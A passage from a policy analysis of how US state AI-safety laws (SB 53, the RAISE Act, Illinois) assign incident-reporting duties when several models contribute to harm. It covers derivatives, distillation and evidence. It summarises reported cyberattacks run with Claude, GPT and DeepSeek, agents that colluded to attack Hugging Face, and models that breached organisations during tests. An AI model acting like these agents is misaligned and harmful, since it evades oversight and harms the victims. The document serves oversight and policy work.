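| A hobbyist fine-tunes an open-weight frontier model with 10^20 | Yes | Original developer only |
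| A company fine-tunes the same frontier model with 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Both companies |

The second case is odd because there is a frontier model but no frontier developer. A commenter on *More on SB 53* suggested interpreting a fine-tuner's total to include the original training run. The company that fine-tuned C would then be a frontier developer, but so would the hobbyist, after spending perhaps a few dollars. That interpretation is hard to defend given the words "the person has used" and the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

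Illinois may differ. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This definition omits the reference to what the person has used, so a state lawyer would find it easier to add the original developer's computing power to the fine-tuner's.

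*More on SB 53* points out that large companies can avoid the duties by customising someone else's model. A bank with billions in revenue could fine-tune an open-weight frontier model, connect it to its own systems and have no duties under the acts. If that model were involved in an incident, only the original developer might have to report, and that developer might know nothing about the bank's changes.

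### SB 1047's derivatives

SB 1047 dealt with altered models directly. It covered each large model and also each "covered model derivative", which in AGORA's text meant any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy with changes unrelated to fine-tuning, which could include removing safeguards;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million;
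- a copy combined with other software.

Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and became its developer. The compute threshold was 30 percent of the 10^26 operations required for a model trained from scratch.

Read literally, the fine-tuning clause covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million, which left out the cheapest and most likely changes. If a hobbyist spent $1,000 on fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards, the altered copy would not be a derivative unless the hobbyist also combined it with other software. The drafters probably meant $10 million as an upper limit.

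SB 53 has no category for derivatives, but the original developer can still be responsible for harm involving an altered copy of its model. An altered copy of a frontier model is normally still a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The original developer also deployed it, because deployment includes making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software". If an attacker uses the altered copy, the developer's responsibility depends on whether its deployment materially contributed to the harm. The developer might argue that a copy narrowed to a single task is no longer general-purpose, but most fine-tuning doesn't remove a model's other abilities.

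SB 53, unlike SB 1047, sets no point at which responsibility for a model passes to someone else. Someone who fine-tuned a model extensively enough became its developer under SB 1047. The original developer remains a possible contributor under SB 53 however many times the model is changed, although a court might eventually consider its part too small to be material.

### The dispute over responsibility after release

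Critics of these laws argue that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights. *More on SB 53* warns that the original developer may never learn about a modification, and that the person who made it may be anonymous. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren was concerned during the debate over SB 1047 that the bill could make the original developers of open-source models liable for what others did with them. The business groups that asked for an exemption from SB 53 made a similar argument about unaffiliated companies.

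Defenders of open release can also point to its public benefits. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company, and a university can study the model's internal workings. If the developer were held responsible for every later modification, it might stop publishing weights, and both these users and the attackers would lose access.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, argues against ending the original developer's responsibility whenever someone fine-tunes its model. He thinks this would amount to no rules for open models, because a developer could add safeguards that are trivial to undo. On this view, the release is the developer's decisive act, because the developer can foresee that people will remove safeguards and can't recall the copies afterwards. The ARCH Act's five-year liability rule for published weights reflects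 a similar view.

A developer's lack of control over derivatives is a good argument against duties that require control. SB 1047 reflected this argument by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled, and to report only incidents affecting those derivatives. Its duty to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from causing critical harm also covered those the developer did not control. This division is sensible because developers can pay specialists to remove the safeguards and test the resulting model before release, whether or not the developers could stop a stranger from removing them later.

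SB 53 also requires little of developers after release. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the act doesn't require it to monitor downloaded copies. *More on SB 53* raised the concern that third-party changes would oblige the original developer to publish new transparency reports, and proposed a sentence to prevent this. The enacted text omits that sentence, but it requires a transparency report only before or when a frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. A developer therefore appears not to have to publish one for a third party's modified version that it doesn't deploy itself.

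The harm threshold is more likely to be the only ground for a report when a model is open-weight. If the developer's licence lets anyone modify the weights, most modifications are authorised, so the separate ground of unauthorised access or modification will rarely apply.

A developer of open-weight models must forecast more because the release is permanent. If attackers combine a closed model with a new model, the closed model's developer can add a filter or close accounts. The developer of an open-weight frontier model can do neither for copies already in circulation, so its assessment should allow for combinations with models that other companies release later.

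### Distillation in the original RAISE Act

An open-weight model can gain some of its abilities from a closed model through distillation, without containing any of the closed model's weights. Business Standard's *Anthropic-Alibaba dispute puts AI distillation under spotlight* explains that a distilled model needs much less computing power to perform competitively. Such a model can therefore gain abilities close to a frontier model's while staying below 10^26 operations.

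The 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, as recorded in AGORA, counted a model as a frontier model if a developer had produced it by applying "knowledge distillation" to a larger frontier model and the new model's computing cost exceeded $5 million. The act defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

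The clause would mainly have extended the duties to smaller distilled models from companies that already qualified as large developers, because the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a $6 million distilled one would have had no duties. The clause also didn't cover models distilled from a distilled model.

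New York repealed the clause when it adopted California's rules on which models the law covers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes. SB 1047 didn't cover distilled models either, because it counted only copies of a covered model as derivatives, and a distilled model is not a copy.

A distilled model is now a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10^26 operations. The computing power used to train the stronger model doesn't count, because the text covers only the training and later modification of the model itself. The repeal is poor evidence on whether the stronger model's developer contributed to harm that the distilled model caused, because the repealed clause didn't address that question.

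### What developers have said about distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. All three have published weights for some of their models. Anthropic later accused operators linked to Alibaba of running a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million interactions between 22 April and 5 June. Business Standard reported that Alibaba denied wrongdoing and that nobody had independently verified the allegations.

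OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to a U.S. House committee dated 12 February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs". The letter also described methods that combine generated data with "reinforcement-style preference optimisation". RAISE's old definition covered only supervised learning, so a company using such methods could have disputed whether the definition applied.

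In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). A month later, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's Astra.

These companies were defending their businesses and, in Anthropic's case, arguing for export controls on chips, but their statements could be used against them if a distilled model was involved in a catastrophe. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". A lawyer for the state could cite this as evidence that the American models' contribution was material. Anthropic also warned that illicitly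 distilled models may lack safeguards and could help with cybercrime or biological weapons. That warning would make it difficult to argue that such harm was unforeseeable.

Anthropic could reasonably reply that its claim concerned the companies' overall progress, whereas the statute requires a material contribution to deaths, injuries or damage. The connection between distillation and the harm is plausible if distillation improved a model's ability to find software flaws and an attacker used that ability, but weak if it only made the model's answers clearer.

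### Whether the closed model contributed

Suppose C's developer trained C on A's outputs, which gave C the skill it used in the attack. Under the test that combines but-for and redundant causes, A contributed to 50 injuries, one short of the threshold. But C was necessary for all 90 injuries. If A materially contributed to everything C did, A's total rises to 90, while B's stays at 60.

A's developer would object that this chain of causes is too long, particularly if C's developer used fraudulent accounts and broke A's terms of service. Those facts would help the developer defend against a negligence claim. They matter less to whether A contributed, because the definition of catastrophic risk doesn't require the developer to be at fault. A also still counts as deployed despite the fraud, because its developer had already made it available to other customers.

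Suppose the attacker used only B and C, which together injured 70 people. A's developer would probably have no duty to report, because a regulator would have to establish two difficult points. The first is that the definition covers a case where A's deployment contributes while B carries out the dangerous conduct, which is the less natural reading. The second is that the attack "pertains" to one of the developer's own frontier models, even though A took no direct part in it.

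If the attacker used only C, A's developer would have nothing to report under the harm threshold, because no frontier model was involved. The reporting ground for unauthorised access to weights wouldn't apply either, since distillation copies a model's answers without accessing its weights.

A marginal count would be even more lenient toward distillation, because A's developer could subtract the injuries that an attacker could cause with C, even though C has that capability only because it was distilled from A. A legislature could prevent this by excluding from the baseline any model trained on the outputs of the model being assessed.

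California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to make its first recommendations on updating the definition of "frontier model" by 1 January 2027. The department must consider input from the open-source community and whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. A distillation clause would be difficult to reconcile with the verification requirement, because the developer usually has the best records of what its model was trained on.

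## Whether each model's part can be established

The invented attack injured 90 people, and would have injured 70 without A, 60 without B and 10 with C alone. After a real attack, someone would have to work out these numbers. A whole-harm count requires the total number injured and some evidence that a model took a real part. Shares and marginal counts also require estimates of the harm that other combinations of models would have caused, which nobody observes.

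Security researchers have described several real attacks that used more than one developer's models. Most involved stolen data or passwords. None is known to have been a catastrophe under the state laws, which require more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage.

### Attacks that used several developers' models

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025) reported that the malware used AI coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon to look for data worth stealing. The security company Snyk found that the malware tried several of these tools on the victim's machine. According to The Stack, the malicious versions stayed online for five hours and developers at multiple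 organisations downloaded them hundreds of times.

This is the parallel pattern, in which each model does the same job. Investigators could sort many of the victims by which AI tools each one had installed. On a machine with all three tools, any of them might have found a given file, so investigators would also need a record of which tool found which file.

A breach of Mexican government systems between December 2025 and February 2026 looks more like a chain. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, recovered a large collection of the unknown attacker's material and asked Dragos, another security company, to study the part that concerned a water utility serving Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the tools, including a 17,000-line program. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected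 data and produce structured reports in Spanish. An attempt to reach the utility's industrial systems failed.

Dragos calls Claude the "primary technical executor". This is the closest any of these accounts comes to ranking the models, but it ranks them by the work they did, not by their contribution to the harm. If the GPT analysis showed the attacker which server to try next, it may have been necessary for a theft that the attacker carried out with Claude. CNews' *Гибридный заход* (2026), which relays findings from the Russian security company F6, describes this sequence in what appears to be the same campaign, with Claude receiving the results of OpenAI's analysis of internal servers and then helping with the break-in.

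Early coverage, such as Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (25 February 2026), focused on Claude. GPT's analytical role became clearer in later technical accounts. A developer with 72 hours to report would be working from the early accounts.

The breach also shows how hard it is to count incidents. The summaries in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents are machine-written and do not represent its official views. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) records the theft of 150 gigabytes of taxpayer and voter data as one event involving both companies' models. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) is a separate entry, although Dragos treats the utility as one victim of a larger campaign. Neither classification has legal weight, but officials applying the words "a single incident"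 would also have to decide whether to count attacks in one campaign together or separately.

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a wider campaign. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries with the help of at least two commercial AI providers, which AWS does not name. The attacker used one mainly to develop tools and plan attacks, and turned to the other for extra plans when stuck inside a particular network. Investigators could therefore separate the networks where the attacker consulted both services from those where one was enough, but AWS gives neither that breakdown nor each service's share.

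AWS judges that an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team, which compares the campaign with a world that has no AI services. Measuring how much one provider added would require a comparison with what would have happened if only the other provider's service had been available. The attacker might have got much the same plans from whichever service remained. AWS also attributes the campaign's success to exposed login pages and weak passwords, which are causes outside any model.

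Later cases combine closed and open-weight models, as the invented attack does. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) relays a WIRED report on four groups active between May and August. Their victims included health care organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. The groups used mostly versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, and found ways to leave their campaigns running unattended for fairly long periods. This lack of supervision could matter more than how the work was divided, because the cyberattack clause in the state laws requires conduct with no meaningful human supervision.

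The security company Hunt.io found another group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, together with a DeepSeek model. In a passage quoted in Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*, Hunt.io calls both "working parts of the intrusion" and gives a single list of tasks for the two. This would support a finding that each played a real part, but not an estimate of what percentage either contributed.

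Sometimes an attacker combines the models' work before the attack begins. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes an operator who built a scanning program with both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Over about seven weeks, the operation collected 2,975 working keys and other credentials. An investigator with the right records might find out which model wrote which lines, but the thefts came from the program as a whole.

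### Evidence that careless attackers leave behind

The AWS researchers learned about the AI services because the attacker had left plans and source code on a public server. The four groups CrowdStrike described had also left their systems open. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, could identify DeepSeek as the main model in one attack because the attacker's AI agent had started a file server that exposed its session logs.

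These cases therefore give little indication of what investigators could learn when an attacker is careful. They also make attribution look easier than it usually is, since most of the evidence came from the attackers' side rather than from the victims' networks or the developers. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* describes what may be the most detailed record. Investigators received a compromised computer that held full installations of both agents, with their prompts, session logs and records of policy violations.

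Without such a find, even naming the models can be difficult:

- In May 2026, Google disrupted a criminal group that had used a language model to find an unknown software flaw. According to WTOP News' *Google disrupts hackers using AI to exploit an unknown weakness* (2026), Google did not reveal which model the group used, only that it was probably neither its own Gemini nor Anthropic's Claude Mythos.
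- The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 could not always identify the models that Chinese state-affiliated hackers used, as The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reported. In one attack on a Taiwanese company's email system, it said only that the model was likely DeepSeek's.
- NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes a platform that had checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses and kept a separate evidence log for each. Researchers had those details but did not identify the underlying models.

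The platform in the last case, CyberStrikeAI, is one of several open-source attack frameworks now in criminal use. The FBI issued an alert about another, ARTEX, on 13 November 2026. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports Google's view that such tools are fast but leave traces in network traffic and code. Those traces may identify the framework but not the model it uses.

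Even a record that names a model can be wrong. In November 2026, an intruder replaced a DeepSeek model hosted by the company Prime Intellect with a copy altered to stop refusing requests, and the copy stayed in place for about 53 hours. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that the copy scored the same as the original on tests of ability but refused only 1 of 100 harmful prompts on one benchmark, compared with 98 for the original. A customer's log from that period would name the original. If an attacker had used the service then, investigators relying on the log might have blamed DeepSeek's safeguards for failures the intruder caused.

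*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent live customer conversations through Claude and trained on the responses. If the customers also received those responses, some may have been reading Claude's output while thinking they were using Moonshot's or DeepSeek's chatbot. Confirming this would require comparing Anthropic's records with those of the company running the chatbot.

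### Many agents from one developer

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved far more agents than any of these cases, but they all came from OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

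METR could produce such figures because one company had run all the agents and could supply the records. OpenAI's total would also be the same under a share count as under a whole-harm count, because there is no other developer to assign part of the harm to. Even so, OpenAI needed time to recognise its own agents. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery to 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

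A model's presence on a victim's systems is weak evidence that it contributed to the harm. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that Hugging Face, the victim, analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another developer, the Chinese company Zhipu, after leading American models had declined to help. Someone who searched Hugging Face's systems for signs of AI use would have found GLM-5.2, even though it had helped the victim.

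Test incidents at several developers in 2026 pose the opposite problem, because the developers were separate but linked to the same outside evaluation firm, Irregular. For example, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

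If one faulty test setup let A attack a company in April and B attack another in June, the ordinary meaning of "a single incident" would favour counting two, because the tests had different dates, models and victims and neither model helped the other. A regulator could still call them a single incident because they had the same origin, which is roughly how the oil and nuclear treaties define an incident. On a broad whole-harm count, A's developer would then have to include people whom only B had injured.

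The firm that ran both tests might be the only party with evidence about both. An evaluator that has not trained a frontier model has no duty to report under the state laws, although it could use their public reporting channels.

### Experiments on finding the responsible agent

Even with complete logs, investigators may disagree about which agent was responsible. Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which several AI agents work together on an ordinary task and fail.

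Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the step of its decisive error, meaning the earliest error that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The researchers then asked language models to make the same judgements from the logs. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Giving a model the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, and going through it step by step worked better for finding the error.

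Other researchers soon improved on these results. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) had a model infer the hidden cause of a failure, propose a correction and predict whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Accuracy in finding the faulty step rose from 16.7 to 47.5 percent for software-generated systems, and from 12.1 to 29.3 percent for more complex, human-designed ones. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replayed failed runs with corrections, inserted known errors into successful runs, and trained a small model on the results. That model outperformed much larger general-purpose models on the same benchmark by up to 18 percent.

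An investigator who is wrong about the step half the time would not persuade a court, but the benchmark's assumption that each failure has one decisive error by one agent may be a bigger problem. In the invented attack, either A or B, with C's help, would have injured 30 people. Correcting only A or only B would not have prevented those injuries, so nobody is responsible for them under the benchmark's definition. The but-for test has the same gap. Where A and B were both necessary, only the one that went wrong first is responsible under the definition.

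The replay method comes closer to what a marginal count needs, because it tests what would have happened without a given model. After a cyberattack, though, investigators would need copies of the victims' systems and the exact versions of all the models, and developers retire closed models and change them without notice. The same prompt can also produce different actions on different runs, so investigators would have to repeat each replay many times and could give only a range, such as 35 to 80 people injured without A. A's marginal count would then be anywhere from 10 to 55, so nobody could tell whether it passed the threshold.

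### Who holds the evidence

The facts about the invented attack would be spread among people and companies that have little reason to cooperate.

| Fact | Who could supply it |
|---|---|
| 90 people were injured | Hospitals and public authorities |
| A took part | A's developer, or whoever finds the attacker's files |
| A acted on a particular patient | The hospital's network records, matched with A's logs |
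| 70 people would have been injured without A | Someone able to test B and C together |
| 60 people would have been injured without B | Someone able to test A and C together |
| 10 people would have been injured with C alone | Anyone able to run C |

Because anyone can download C, its developer may have no record that the attacker used it, but anyone can test what it can do. For B, a closed model, logs exist, but outsiders cannot easily run the same test, especially if B's developer has since blocked the behaviour in question.

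Attackers know that hosted models leave records. DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă* describes a Google report on an espionage group that had attacked several American hospitals. The group installed a model on the computers it had broken into, where commercial providers could not monitor it. In an attack like that, the hospital's computers might hold the only evidence of what the model did.

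A developer can check its own part once someone alerts it. After Gambit published its findings on Mexico, Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quoted a press report that Anthropic had investigated the claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Anthropic could not see in its own logs what the same attacker had asked OpenAI's models to do.

A criminal investigation is the most likely way to bring all the records together, since police and prosecutors can obtain them from several companies with warrants or subpoenas. Injured patients can also demand documents from the developers they sue. Both routes usually take months or years and depend on the companies having kept the logs. New York's act requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but its reporting section sets no period for keeping records of what users did.

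### What the state agencies would see

The three states ask for similar reports on different schedules.

| State | Deadline | Recipient | Public summaries begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | 2027 |
| New York | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 2028 |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 2029 |

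All three also require the developer to notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The annual public summaries contain only anonymised and combined information, so two developers could not use them to learn that they had reported the same attack. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out the Illinois duties, which closely follow New York's.

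A developer's reporting duty in New York covers incidents pertaining to "one or more of its frontier models", and the report need not mention a competitor's model. If the developers of A and B both report the hypothetical attack, the state receives two accounts of the same event, each without the other model's part.

Under the New York State Legislature's text, the 72 hours start when a developer has a "reasonable belief". If the whole harm counts, A's developer could form that belief from its own logs and the news. If only A's share or marginal contribution counts, its developer would also need facts about B that it might never get. Both developers could then argue in good faith that the period had not begun.

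Any of these rules gives a developer some reason to avoid investigating closely, because a company that keeps few logs learns less and may have to file fewer reports. The share and marginal counts strengthen this incentive, because each missing fact about another model gives the developer a reason to delay reporting.

Officials can match some incident reports that the developers cannot. New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies, taking into account how severe the incident is and whether the risk continues. It must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General. California's law allows its Attorney General and emergency services office to share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. Officials in two states could therefore discover that each state had received a report about a different model involved in the same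 attack.

The sharing provisions name government bodies, not companies. They do not specify whether an official who has matched the two reports may tell A's developer what B's developer reported. California officials must consider risks to trade secrets and security when they pass reports on, and New York officials may consider them. The reporting sections also do not let the agency demand a company's logs. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would create a federal desk for 72-hour reports but would not give it subpoena power.

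### The European approach

The EU's AI Act (2024) avoids much of this difficulty because its definition of a serious incident is easier to meet. It covers any incident in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including a person's death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, so nobody has to divide 90 injuries among the models to decide whether a threshold has been passed.

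Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report relevant information about serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. If C took 4 × 10^25 operations, as in the earlier example, its developer would probably have duties in Europe but none in California. Publishing the weights would not remove the European duties.

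A voluntary Code of Practice (2025) sets detailed reporting rules for companies that sign it. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company must report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model led to the harm, even indirectly.

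The Code also covers much of what the state reports leave out. A signatory describes the chain of events and its model's involvement, updates the report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and later provides a root cause analysis. It should check police and media reports as well as its own logs, and make it easy for users and companies that build on its model to send information. Under these terms, A's developer could file within days based on a suspicion and add B's role when it emerged. But the AI Office would still depend on what each company chose to find out.

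"Indirectly" could cover a model that only translated an attacker's emails. If every developer with a distant connection reports, the office receiving the reports may struggle to see which ones matter. The state laws' "materially contribute" standard is a better filter, but developers need more evidence to know whether to report.

### Making models traceable

California's SB 1047, which came close to becoming law, would have required developers to take reasonable care, before releasing a model, that the model's actions and any critical harms resulting from them could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to it. The text in AGORA extends this duty to the model's derivatives and limits it to what is "reasonably possible". SB 53 contains no similar duty.

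The bill did not name a technique. A company might have complied by keeping usage logs or by marking a model's output so that software could recognise it later. Such measures would help to establish that A took part, which is what the whole-harm count requires. They would do little to divide the 30 injuries that either A or B could have caused, because even a perfect record of what A did would not show what B would have done without A. The bill also required developers to keep their safety test results, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards. Those results would have been more useful for dividing the injuries.

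*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses tools that would work across companies, including real-time monitoring, activity logs, and identifiers that agents would show to the services they deal with. If hospitals accepted only agents with an identifier, a hospital's own records would show which agents had been in its network, and investigators would not need to begin with the developers. Identifiers would be most useful when honest owners' agents interact badly. A criminal has a strong reason to remove or forge the identifier, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home can also switch off its logs.

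Another objection to sharing logs is that they contain people's private conversations and companies' source code. A central store of them would be a tempting target for the same attackers. Developers could instead keep their own logs for a fixed period and release the relevant parts when an investigator asks. This would expose less, but it requires an investigator with the authority to request them.

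American aviation has such an investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board. It can subpoena records after a crash and is separate from the confidential system pilots use to report near misses. The federal government created a similar body for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. It published a detailed account of a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service, but it had no subpoena power and relied on companies to cooperate. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a breach of American telephone networks.
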